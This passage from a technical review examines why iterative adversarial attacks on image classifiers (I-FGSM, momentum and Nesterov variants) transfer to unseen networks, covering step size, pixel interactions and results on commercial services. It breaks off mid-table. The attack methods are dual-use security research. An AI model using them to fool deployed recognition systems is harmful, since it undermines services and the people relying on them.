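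The results for larger changes fit the overfitting argument poorly. Adam ran for 100 steps, by which point the loss had converged, and it fooled every surrogate on every image. Averaged over all twenty pairs of networks, its images fooled the target 80% of the time, compared with 74% for FGSM images with the same average change. Running many steps and fooling the surrogate every time did not harm transfer here. The test used only 100 images and a change larger than ε = 16 allows. Adam also averages past gradients, so it is less greedy than I-FGSM. Even so, the result suggests that the size of the change may matter more than the number of steps.

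### More steps, less transfer

In their most direct test, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with ε = 16, varying the number of steps from 1 to 10, and then tried the images on three other networks. I-FGSM's success rate on these networks gradually fell as the number of steps grew. With one step the attack is the same as FGSM, so their main results include the success rates for both 1 and 10 steps.

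| Network | Success rate, 1 step | Success rate, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 (surrogate) | 72.3% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% |

The paper says that these results prove the overfitting argument. They resemble the classic sign of overfitting, in which performance on training data improves while performance on test data gets worse. But that pattern normally appears over a single training run, whereas each point on Dong and colleagues' curve comes from a different attack with a different step size, because their algorithm sets α = ε/T. The ten-step attack also tends to change the image less overall, because some pixels stop short of the border.

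Dong and colleagues describe only a decline in transfer as the number of steps increases, which doesn't quite fit the argument either. If FGSM underfits the surrogate and ten steps overfit it, transfer should be best somewhere in between, just as a network generalizes best when training stops at the right moment.

Transfer does not always decline with more steps. The step test used only Inception v3 as the surrogate, but the main results cover three more. Ten steps did better than one when Inception v4 was the surrogate and Inception v3 the target (35.8% against 32.7%), and also from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3 (37.8% against 32.6%). These are the only two exceptions among the twelve pairs. If I-FGSM overfits, how much this reduces transfer depends on the target, and sometimes the better optimisation more than makes up for it.

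### Interactions between pixels

None of this explains what an iterative attack fits that a single step misses. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) proposed an answer from game theory. They treat the pixel changes as players who cooperate to fool the network, and argue that iterative attacks make the changes depend more heavily on each other. A change that works only in combination with many others is more likely to fail on a network that responds to the combination differently. This dependence resembles the "co-adaptations" that Kurakin and colleagues suspected in their printed photographs, but it is defined in a way that lets researchers measure it.

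Take a finished adversarial change δ and apply it only to the pixels in some set S, leaving the rest of the image alone. Let v(S) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, both taken before the network converts scores into probabilities. The interaction between pixels i and j is then

Iᵢⱼ = average over S of [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

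where S ranges over all sets that contain neither pixel. The average gives each size of set equal weight. If changing i alone adds 1 to the score, changing j alone adds 1, and changing both adds 5, then the interaction for that S is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. A positive value means that the two changes reinforce each other, and a negative one that they get in each other's way.

A loss with two pixels shows why more steps should produce more interaction. Let u and v now be the changes to the two pixels, and let

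J = 3u + v + uv

The last term is the interaction. The gradient is (3 + v, 1 + u), so raising either pixel makes the other more effective. The attacks here, like those in the proof, step along the gradient itself rather than its sign. One step of size 2 moves the image to (6, 2), where the interaction is 12. Two steps of size 1 go first to (3, 1), where the gradient is (4, 4), and then to (7, 5), where the interaction is 35. Some of the difference arises because the two-step change is longer, but stretching the one-step change to the same length raises its interaction only to about 22. The rest arises because the two-step attack recomputes the gradient at (3, 1), where v has become more effective, and so raises v by 4 in the second step after raising it by 1 in the first.

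The general proof does the same for all pixels at once. It approximates the loss by a quadratic function:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a table whose entry Hᵢⱼ gives the rate at which pixel i's derivative changes as pixel j changes. If the loss takes the place of the class scores in v(S), the interaction between i and j is approximately δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ. A single step of total size αm produces the change αm·g. After m steps of size α, the change is approximately

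αm·g + ½α²m(m − 1)·Hg + …

The term with Hg arises because each later gradient is computed after the pixels have already moved. When Wang and colleagues substitute both changes into the formula for the interaction and average over all pairs of pixels, the difference is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared entries of Hg. This sum can't be negative, so the multi-step attack has at least as much interaction on average as the single-step attack.

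The proof ignores the sign function and the clipping. It also drops higher powers of H on the grounds that the entries of H are small, which Wang and colleagues checked on three CIFAR-10 networks. Small entries in H do not guarantee small entries in its powers, since each entry of H² is a sum over every pixel in the image.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, removed this last difficulty by considering infinitely many infinitely small steps with total size β and keeping all powers of the Hessian H. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, a single step moves the image by β times the gradient's component. The multi-step attack moves it by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ times that component, which is 3.2 times as far when βλ = 2. Many small steps therefore favour the directions in which the loss curves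 upwards most steeply. The result still requires that the loss is quadratic and that the network's internal units do not switch on or off as the image changes.

In this version the total interaction is δᵀHδ, which includes each pixel's interaction with itself. Half of this quantity appears in the quadratic formula above, as the amount by which the loss exceeds its linear approximation. The theorem therefore means that small steps exploit curvature better than one large step, as one would expect of a better optimiser. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the loss never curves downwards, so it has no isolated peaks inside the box where an attack could get stuck. If their account is right, I-FGSM can overfit its surrogate without getting stuck at such a peak.

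Leaving out the sign function is a serious gap because both FGSM and I-FGSM use it. In the two-pixel example, FGSM with ε = 2 moves to (2, 2). I-FGSM with two steps of size 1 reaches the same point because both derivatives stay positive, so the interaction is 4 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that tiny sign steps roughly approximate gradient steps, but the approximation fails in this example. However, Wang and colleagues measured interactions on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-32 and DenseNet-121, dividing each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches to limit the computation. For changes of equal magnitude, multi-step attacks tended to produce more interaction than single-step attacks.

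### Interaction and transfer

Multi-step attacks produce more interaction and transfer less, which led Wang and colleagues to hypothesize that interaction harms transfer. But they inferred this hypothesis from the same poor transfer it was meant to explain, so it needed separate evidence.

They built adversarial examples on two ResNets and tested them on two DenseNets, and vice versa. They varied the interaction between the changes by adjusting how strongly the attack penalised large changes, and they stopped every attack at the same Euclidean length. The more the changes interacted on the surrogate, the less they moved the target's scores towards a wrong class. Zhang and colleagues report the same strong negative correlation for 50 images. Because the length was constant, the correlation cannot be a side effect of larger changes transferring better. But each data point is an average over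 all images for one setting of an iterative attack, so the correlation doesn't directly compare I-FGSM with FGSM.

Attacks that transfer well also tend to have little interaction, but lower interaction does not always bring better transfer. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, ordinary PGD had an average interaction of 0.93 and a mean success rate of 39% on six target models. An attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image had an interaction of 0.27 and a success rate of 73%. A third attack, which gives more weight to gradients passing through the network's shortcut connections, had an interaction of only 0.04, but its success rate was no higher, at 72%.

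Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why interaction should reduce transfer. They argue that interaction is larger when one wrong class clearly ranks second on the surrogate, because the attack then pushes the image towards that class. If the surrogate ranks dog second for an image of a cat and the target ranks horse second, much of the push does not help fool the target. They call the negative correlation between interaction and transfer proven, but the proof assumes that networks usually rank different classes second. Liu and colleagues' data give this assumption some support. When images computed on VGG-16 also fooled another network, the two networks agreed on the wrong label in only 17% to 23% of cases, though this is still far more often than chance would produce among 999 wrong labels.

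The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change the interaction directly. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average interaction from the loss that PGD maximises, so the attack was penalised for high interaction. With ε = 16, this raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 29.4% to 56.4% when ResNet-34 was the surrogate, and on Inception v4 from 37.6% to 63.0% when DenseNet-201 was the surrogate. They selected the best of 100 steps for each method, so the ordinary attack's lower success was not just a result of running too long. When they used three surrogates at once, the penalty reduced success on one of them, ResNet-152, from 99.9% to 94.1%, but increased it on most other networks. One would expect this trade-off if the ordinary attack overfits its surrogates.

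The penalty may do more than prevent overfitting, however. When Wang and colleagues removed the classification loss and had the attack do nothing except minimise interaction, the images still fooled other networks moderately often, and more often than random noise did. They suggest that such changes damage the patterns a network uses to recognise the image. The formula points to a simpler reason. Averaged over all pairs, the interaction is proportional to the average over patches i of

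v(all patches) − v(all except i) − v(i alone) + v(none)

Minimising the penalty rewards the attack for every patch that pushes the network towards a wrong class by itself. The penalty is therefore partly an attack itself, which may explain some of the improvement in transfer.

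## Whether the number of steps or the size of the change is to blame

The most direct evidence that Dong and colleagues had for overfitting was that I-FGSM transferred worse as they raised the number of steps from one to ten. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, also varied the number of steps, but they kept the step size fixed instead of shrinking it. In their tests transfer improved with more steps, and with enough of them I-FGSM overtook FGSM. They concluded that I-FGSM transfers poorly because it takes too few steps, not too many. (This is a different team from the one that proved the theorem about interactions.)

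### More steps of a fixed size

Zhang and colleagues built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs, with ε = 16, and tested them on several other networks. For a given step size, more steps improved transfer. For a given number of steps, a larger step size α also improved transfer, especially when there were few steps. (The paper's sentence on this second result has "increasing T" where it should have α, since the figure it describes compares step sizes.) Transfer eventually levelled off but did not fall. The same happened when they added momentum or random changes to the input.

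Zhang and colleagues' standard setting was 20 steps of size 4. At this setting, I-FGSM fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.4% of the images, ResNet-152 on 85.2% and Inception v3 on 34.8%. Dong and colleagues had reported 16% to 38% for ten steps. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the networks differ and Zhang and colleagues' test set includes some images that the networks misclassify even without an attack.

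They also recorded how each network ranked the correct class among the 1,000 classes. On average, it fell to 753rd place on the surrogate and to between 8th and 61st on the five target models. To push it further down, they subtracted the average cross-entropy over all classes from the cross-entropy loss. The correct class then came last on the surrogate for almost every image, and its average rank on the targets roughly doubled. Success rates on the targets rose by 0.4 to 2.5 points. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, four of the five success rates fell slightly, none by more than two points. Fitting the adversarial examples much more closely to the surrogate therefore did little harm to transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the inverse relationship that Kurakin and colleagues had suspected.

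### How sign flips shrink the change

The 2017 and 2022 curves do not contradict each other, because the two teams set the step size differently. Dong and colleagues used α = ε/T. Suppose that k of a pixel's T steps go backwards, against its overall direction. The other T − k steps go forwards, so the pixel ends at a distance of

(T − k)·ε/T − k·ε/T = ε(1 − 2k/T)

from its original value. With ε = 16 and ten steps, one backward step leaves a change of 12.8, two leave 9.6, and five leave nothing at all. FGSM would have changed the pixel by the full 16. Going from one step to ten therefore does two things at once. The attack gets fresh gradients, and it makes a smaller change to the image.

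If the sign of a pixel's change were random at every step, its typical total change (the root mean square) would shrink to ε/√T, or about 5 after ten steps with ε = 16. Real pixels fall between that and the full 16.

A fixed step size has the opposite bias. With α = 1, a single step changes each pixel by only 1, and no pixel can reach the edge of the box before the 16th step. The table shows where a pixel ends up if one step in five goes backwards. (With a single step, there is no backward step.)

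| Number of steps | Final change with α = 16/T | Final change with α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 6 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 12 |

The change gets smaller in one column, matching the fall in transfer in 2017, and larger in the other, matching the rise in 2022. So the early part of Zhang and colleagues' curve is no fairer a test of overfitting than Dong and colleagues' curve.

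Clipping removes most of this bias once the steps add up to well over ε. With α = 4, eight steps in the same direction carry a pixel from one edge of the box to the other, so a pixel whose last eight steps all go the same way ends on the edge no matter how often it changed direction before. With α = ε/T, a pixel reaches the edge only if all T steps go the same way, so it can't make up for a backward step.

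### How far size explains transfer

The total change is usually measured by its L2 norm, or Euclidean length. Zhang and colleagues found a high positive correlation between this norm and I-FGSM's transfer. However, both grow with the number of steps, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already warned that an attack may transfer better only because it changes the image more. Dong and colleagues themselves mention a larger L2 norm as a possible reason why momentum helps.

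*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) provides more direct evidence from commercial image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. Across the attacks tested, the L2 norm of the change had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the rate at which the services mislabelled the images. FGSM's rate was about seven percentage points higher than PGD's. To test whether size alone helps, the researchers added random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. They redrew the noise until it fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times. Google's service mislabelled 39.1% of these images and Amazon's 16.5%, more than for many of the gradient-based attacks with the same limit per pixel. These rates include images that the services would have mislabelled anyway, but they still show that random noise at the full limit can fool a service more often than a much smaller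 change computed from gradients.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that I-FGSM could never transfer better than FGSM if only the L2 norm mattered. FGSM already has practically the largest norm that the box allows, so when I-FGSM transfers better, its extra gradients must be changing the pixels in better directions.

An appendix to Dong and colleagues' paper supports this. They repeated their attacks with a limit on the L2 norm of the change to the image instead of on the change to each pixel, and followed the gradient itself rather than its sign. The table gives the average success rates over all surrogates.

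| Limit and target models | One step | Ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit per pixel, ordinary networks | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Limit on L2 norm, ordinary networks | 42% | 42% |
| Limit on L2 norm, networks trained to resist attack | 33% | 22% |

The comparison still favours the one-step attack, because ten steps of length ε/10 add up to ε only if they all point the same way, so the iterative attack ends with a shorter change. Even so, the one-step attack loses its lead on ordinary networks. It keeps a clear lead on networks trained to resist attack. The iterative attack's shorter change may be the reason, but these figures are not enough to tell.

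The best evidence that something besides size and step count limits I-FGSM's transfer comes from Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. They ran PGD for 40 steps of size 2 with ε = 16, so the steps could add up to five times the change allowed per pixel. They compared it with eleven other attacks on 5,000 images that all the surrogates classified correctly. For a given surrogate, the L2 norms of the changes differed little between attacks and had little correlation with transfer. The commercial study probably found a much stronger correlation because it covered a much wider range of sizes, having included attacks such as DeepFool that look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

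PGD fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on every image, but the same adversarial images fooled DenseNet-121 only 49% of the time, VGG-16 41% and Inception v3 12%. When the attack also resized and padded the image at random before each gradient computation, these rates rose to 85%, 76% and 44%. Neither too few steps nor a smaller change can easily explain gaps this wide.

PGD's 41% on VGG-16 is also lower than the 54.6% that FGSM reached with the same pair of architectures in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the images and trained weights may differ, but it suggests that an iterative attack does not always overtake FGSM, even with many steps.

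### Targeted attacks and the logit loss

A targeted attack, such as the least-likely-class method, aims for one wrong class chosen in advance. Targeted attacks transfer much less easily than untargeted ones because the target model has to make the same mistake as the surrogate. Researchers usually ran both kinds for 20 steps or fewer. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed that this is far too short for targeted attacks, which kept improving for hundreds of steps, while untargeted attacks reached their best transfer quickly. A run of 300 steps took about three seconds per image.

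Zhao and colleagues also changed the loss. A class's logit is its score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. If z is the logit of the chosen class and p its probability, the cross-entropy for that class is

L = −log p = −z + log(sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

The attack lowers this loss, whose derivative with respect to z is −1 + p. The derivative is −0.5 when p is 0.5 but only −0.01 when p is 0.99, so the gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident in the chosen class. Zhao and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with the logit loss, L = −z, whose derivative with respect to z is always −1. The attack can then keep raising the logit however confident the surrogate is.

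The table shows how often the target model output the chosen class, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16.

| Target model | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
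| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The logit loss and cross-entropy perform similarly after 20 steps, and most of the logit loss's advantage appears later. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack five times and got nearly the same averages, including 71.8% on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used several surrogates, a loss designed to keep gradients large did better than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but worse after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). On Google's commercial service, the logit attack produced the chosen class for 18 of 100 images, and cross-entropy did so for 7.

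The fading gradient is probably not the full reason why the logit loss works better. I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient a hundred times smaller gives exactly the same step, unless the numbers become too small for the computer to handle accurately. The two losses also differ in direction. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is

(1 − p) × (weighted average gradient of the other logits − gradient of the chosen logit)

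The sign function discards the factor 1 − p, so its shrinking has no effect. The weighted average remains, and it makes the attack also push down the other classes, chiefly those that the surrogate still considers likely. Another network may rank those classes differently. The logit loss drops this term and only raises the chosen class. Zhao and colleagues found that a loss that explicitly pushes down the strongest rival also did worse than the logit loss, and they suggest that suppressing other classes hinders the attack.

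### Long runs without the other fixes

Zhao and colleagues' attacks still transferred after 300 steps, but this does not rule out that each extra step makes plain I-FGSM overfit more, because the attacks also used momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing. Earlier researchers had introduced all three to improve transfer, though only random resizing gave substantial targeted transfer when used alone.

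Zhang and colleagues tested targeted attacks with and without these additions, using 200 steps and a ResNet-50 surrogate. With cross-entropy, plain I-FGSM made the surrogate output the chosen class for 92.4% of the images, but DenseNet-121 output it for only 0.5% and VGG-16 for 0.3%. With the additions, the rates on these two models were 38.2% and 26.5%. Their own loss, which weights all the other classes equally, reached 70.2% on DenseNet-121 with the additions but only 3.9% without them. Better losses and longer runs helped mainly when something else kept the attack from relying on features peculiar to the surrogate. This strongly supports the overfitting argument, at least for targeted attacks.

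Long runs sometimes reduce transfer. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested I-FGSM on 18 ImageNet networks and found that fewer steps usually transferred better. In *LGV* (2022), I-FGSM on an ordinary surrogate transferred best at around 50 steps for all eight targets. When the surrogate was made from many sets of weights collected during further training, transfer to two Inception networks was already falling by 50 steps. More often, success levels off. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) puts the plateau at 20 to 30 steps for many attacks. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a targeted attack on commercial multimodal models had an average success rate of 85.5% after 300 steps and 84.5% after 500.

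*SoK* (2023), which compared 20 transfer attacks, recommends running each attack until its success rate stops rising, and comparing attacks by computing time instead of number of steps. It also notes that a real attacker cannot know the best stopping point. FGSM outperforms I-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which uses α = ε/T, possibly in part because FGSM makes a larger change. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, reports the L2 norm for each attack configuration, so readers can at least see differences in size. A cleaner test would move every changed pixel in each finished I-FGSM example to the edge of the box, in the direction it had already moved, and compare the result with FGSM.

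I-FGSM does not always transfer worse the longer it runs. The falling curve of 2017 is weak evidence that it does, because the size of the change varied too. There is better support for the broader claim that plain I-FGSM raises the surrogate's loss largely through features other networks do not share. Yu and colleagues' 40-step attack still transferred poorly although its changes were about as large as those of better attacks. In the interaction experiments by Wang and colleagues, attacks that stopped when their changes reached the same Euclidean length also differed in transfer. These results do not show that I-FGSM gets stuck in a poor local maximum.

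## Momentum

Dong and colleagues added momentum to I-FGSM to help it escape from poor local maxima. Momentum is a standard technique for training networks and goes back to a 1964 paper by Boris Polyak. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of the gradients and steps along that sum instead of along the latest gradient. It fools other networks about twice as often as I-FGSM for the same number of gradient computations. It is less clear that escaping from local maxima explains the improvement.

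### The update rule

MI-FGSM stores a second list of numbers, m, with one entry per pixel value. The attacker picks ε, T and a decay factor μ, sets α = ε/T, and proceeds as follows.

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x, with m₀ = 0.
2. Compute gₜ, the input gradient of J(xₜ, y) on the surrogate.
3. Divide gₜ by its L1 norm ‖gₜ‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
4. Multiply the running sum by μ and add the normalised gradient.
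5. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of its entry in the new sum. Go back to line 2 until T steps are complete.

In two formulas:

mₜ₊₁ = μ·mₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(mₜ₊₁)

I-FGSM does not need the division in line 3, because the sign function discards the scale of each gradient. Momentum sums gradients from different steps, so without the division, a gradient with large entries would outweigh one with small entries. Dong and colleagues noticed that the scale does vary between steps. One reason is the factor 1 − p in the gradient of the cross-entropy, where p is now the probability of the correct class. This factor can grow from 0.01 to nearly 1 as the attack succeeds.

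Suppose a pixel's derivative is +0.01 at the first step and −0.5 at a later one, where the whole gradient is 100 times as large. The raw sum is −0.49, so the later gradient determines the direction of the pixel's change. After normalisation, the later entry is half the size of the first, so the sum is positive. Dong and colleagues note that any other norm would also work.

The decay factor μ sets how much older gradients count. A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ, so with μ = 0.5 its influence halves at every step. With μ = 1, the usual choice, all past normalised gradients count equally. With μ = 0, only the latest gradient remains, and the attack is I-FGSM. A very large μ makes the first gradient outweigh all the others. Every step then moves in the same direction, so T steps of size ε/T add up to one FGSM step.

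### The two-pixel example with momentum

The surrogate's loss in the earlier example was J = u + 3v − v², with ε = 4 and four steps of size 1. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM takes this path.

| Step | Image (u, v) | Normalised gradient | Running sum | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) | u up, v up |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 1.25) | u up, v up |
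| 2 | (2, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.25, 0.75) | u up, v up |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (0.25, −0.75) | (1.5, 0) | u up, v stays |
| 4 | (4, 3) | | | |

At (2, 2) the derivative for v is negative, so I-FGSM decreased v there. MI-FGSM keeps increasing v because the two earlier gradients still outweigh the new one. At (3, 3) the gradients' entries for v cancel exactly, so v doesn't change. With μ = 0.5 the attack would end at (4, 2), like I-FGSM, and with μ = 2 it would end at (4, 4), like FGSM.

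Suppose the target model has the loss u + 3v − 0.45v². It resembles the surrogate's loss but curves less in v, so it peaks at v = 3.33 instead of 1.5.

| Attack | Final image | Loss on the surrogate | Loss on the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | (4, 4) | 0 | 8.8 |
| I-FGSM | (4, 2) | 6 | 8.2 |
| MI-FGSM | (4, 3) | 4 | 8.95 |

I-FGSM reaches the highest loss on the surrogate but the lowest on the target, because it stays close to the surrogate's peak in v, and the target's peak is at a different value of v. MI-FGSM overshoots the surrogate's peak, which lowers its loss on the surrogate but brings its loss on the target close to the maximum of 9.

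The surrogate's loss has only one peak in the box, so MI-FGSM has no poor local maximum to escape. The example shows an attack fitting the surrogate's curvature less closely. MI-FGSM's small lead over FGSM is also due to luck. With eight steps of half the size, MI-FGSM ends at (4, 2.5) and scores 8.7 on the target, just below FGSM but well above I-FGSM's 7.5.

### Results with one surrogate

Dong and colleagues compared the three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. They used ε = 16, ten steps for the iterative attacks and μ = 1. These are the success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

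| Network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 (surrogate) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

With the other three surrogates, MI-FGSM again did best on every target. Over all twelve pairs of ordinary networks, its success rate averaged 52%, compared with 29% for FGSM and 24% for I-FGSM. Against three networks trained to resist attack, its average fell to 17%, still above FGSM's 11% and I-FGSM's 7%. MI-FGSM also did better when the attacker used three other networks together as surrogates, fooling Inception v3 on 87.9% of the images, compared with 72.1% for I-FGSM.

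Unlike I-FGSM, MI-FGSM does not lose transferability in these tests as the number of steps grows. MI-FGSM with one step is the same attack as FGSM, so the table also shows that ten steps of MI-FGSM fooled every target more often than one step did.

To choose μ, Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. On each target, the success rate rose to a single peak at about μ = 1 and then fell. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM and a very large μ gives FGSM, so the sweep starts at one older attack and moves towards the other. Both older attacks transfer much worse than MI-FGSM with μ near 1.

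The size of MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM depends on the networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used a ResNet-50 surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of the images, compared with 54.6% for FGSM.

### The NIPS 2017 contest

Dong and colleagues entered MI-FGSM in a competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, and won both attack tracks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the official account, describes the rules and the winning entries. In the untargeted track, participants submitted programs that had to fool unknown defences. The organisers ran 91 untargeted attacks on 5,000 secret images, with ε set at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16, and tested the altered images against the submitted defences. Each program had at most 500 seconds per 100 images.

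The winning entry fooled the defences 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. This is weak evidence for momentum because the winners also used eight surrogates at once. Sangxia Huang came second with 77.7%, using an iterative sign attack on several surrogates with random image distortions. The published formula for that attack has no momentum term. Huang's entry also had a better worst-case result, fooling the defence that resisted it most 34.1% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the winning entry.

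The other win, in the targeted track, has even less to do with transfer. Dong and colleagues saw no transfer in their targeted attacks, so they attacked several commonly used networks, presumably expecting some of the defences to be built on them. They also changed the update rule. Instead of taking the sign, they divided the gradient by its standard deviation and rounded the running sum to a whole number between −2 and 2, which let some pixels move twice as far as others. Their entry produced the chosen class 40.2% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the runner-up entry.

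### Steadier steps, larger changes

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations for why momentum improves transfer. First, momentum steadies the direction of the updates, which helps the attack leave the small regions that only the surrogate misclassifies. Second, steadier updates cancel each other less, so the final perturbation has a larger L2 norm.

As evidence of steadier updates, they measured the cosine similarity between successive changes to the image, averaged over 1,000 images. It was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. But momentum would produce this result on almost any loss, because successive running sums have most of their terms in common. Suppose that μ = 1 and that the normalised gradients have equal length and nothing to do with each other. The cosine between the sums after s and t steps, with s smaller than t, is then

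√(s/t)

For the ninth and tenth steps, this similarity is 0.95. Taking signs lowers it to about 0.8 if the entries are roughly normally distributed. A high similarity therefore does not show that the attack has found a direction that other networks share, or that it has escaped a poor local maximum.

Momentum's effect on the size of the perturbation is easier to establish. Even if the gradients contained no information, momentum would more than double the typical change to a pixel. With random gradient signs, ten steps of I-FGSM typically change a pixel by about 5 of the permitted 16, as calculated earlier, while MI-FGSM would change it by about 12. The running sum in MI-FGSM often keeps the same sign for many steps, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction.

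Some of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM is therefore probably due to its larger changes, but its lead over FGSM cannot be, because FGSM already makes practically the largest change that the box allows. Dong and colleagues' tests with a limit on the L2 norm confirm this. The momentum attack's average success rate was 68% on ordinary networks and 51% on those trained to resist attack, compared with 42% and 33% for the one-step attack, even though its changes could not be larger than the one-step attack's.

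So momentum must also improve the direction of the change. This may be because it averages gradients. Suppose each gradient has a part that stays similar all along the path and a part specific to the point where the attacker computed it. When the attacker adds up ten gradients, the common part grows tenfold, while the specific parts partly cancel and grow only about √10 ≈ 3.2 times. If other networks are more likely to share the common part, the sum is a better guide to fooling them than any single gradient.

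I-FGSM also averages over steps, since its final change is the sum of ten sign steps. But it averages after taking the signs, so pixels whose signs vary between steps end up with a small change. MI-FGSM averages the gradients first and then takes a full-sized step. On this account, FGSM makes a large change in a poor direction, I-FGSM makes a small change in a better one, and MI-FGSM makes a fairly large change in a better one. That would explain the ranking without appealing to local maxima. If this account is right, I-FGSM examples stretched to the edge of the box, as in the test suggested earlier, should transfer about as well as MI-FGSM examples.

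### Looking ahead with Nesterov's method

Several later attacks keep the running sum but compute the gradient somewhere other than at the current image. Lin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed a technique that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Since the running sum will carry the image onwards in any case, the attacker first jumps ahead along it and computes the gradient there:

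x′ = xₜ + α·μ·mₜ

mₜ₊₁ = μ·mₜ + ∇J(x′, y)/‖∇J(x′, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(mₜ₊₁))

The attacker computes the gradient at the point the jump reaches, but the step still starts from xₜ. This attack, NI-FGSM, takes no more computation than MI-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it fooled Inception v4 on 52.6% of the images. Lin and colleagues varied the number of steps from 4 to 16 and found that NI-FGSM needed fewer steps than MI-FGSM to reach the same success rate.

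Taken literally, the first formula should have almost no effect on the success rate. The gradient for an image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 entries, and normalising makes their absolute values add up to 1. Before the tenth step, the average absolute entry of the running sum is therefore at most 9/268,203, so with α = 1.6 the jump moves a pixel by about 0.00005 on the 0 to 255 scale. Presumably the programs divide by the average absolute entry instead of the sum. For MI-FGSM the two are equivalent, because the sign function discards a constant factor, but for NI-FGSM the jump becomes 268,203 times as long. It would then average about 5 pixel values before the tenth step if the gradients were unrelated, and up to 14 if they were identical.

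Lin and colleagues argue that looking ahead helps the attack escape poor local maxima more easily and quickly. In the two-pixel example, however, the jump means that NI-FGSM reaches the downward slope in v sooner, so it turns back earlier than MI-FGSM and ends at (4, 2), the same point as I-FGSM. It fits the surrogate better than MI-FGSM but scores lower on the target. One example with a single peak is weak evidence about deep networks, but it shows that a more accurate form of momentum need not transfer better. On real networks, the benefit may come from computing gradients at points away from the path, which makes the gradients more varied.

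### Sampling along the previous gradient

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the running sum is the best direction in which to look ahead. They first replaced it with the gradient from the previous step alone, in a variant they call PI-FGSM. This transferred better than NI-FGSM at the same cost. They then took several points along that line, on both sides of the current image, and averaged the gradients:

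ḡₜ = average over i of ∇J(xₜ + cᵢ·ḡₜ₋₁, y)

mₜ₊₁ = μ·mₜ + ḡₜ/‖ḡₜ‖₁

The numbers cᵢ are evenly spaced between −7 and 7 and multiply a gradient, so they are not distances in pixel values. The step along the sign of the sum is the same as before. This attack, EMI-FGSM, uses eleven points per step, so it needs eleven times as many gradient computations as MI-FGSM. The table shows success rates on Inception v4 with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

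| Attack | Where it computes gradients | Gradients in ten steps | Success rate |
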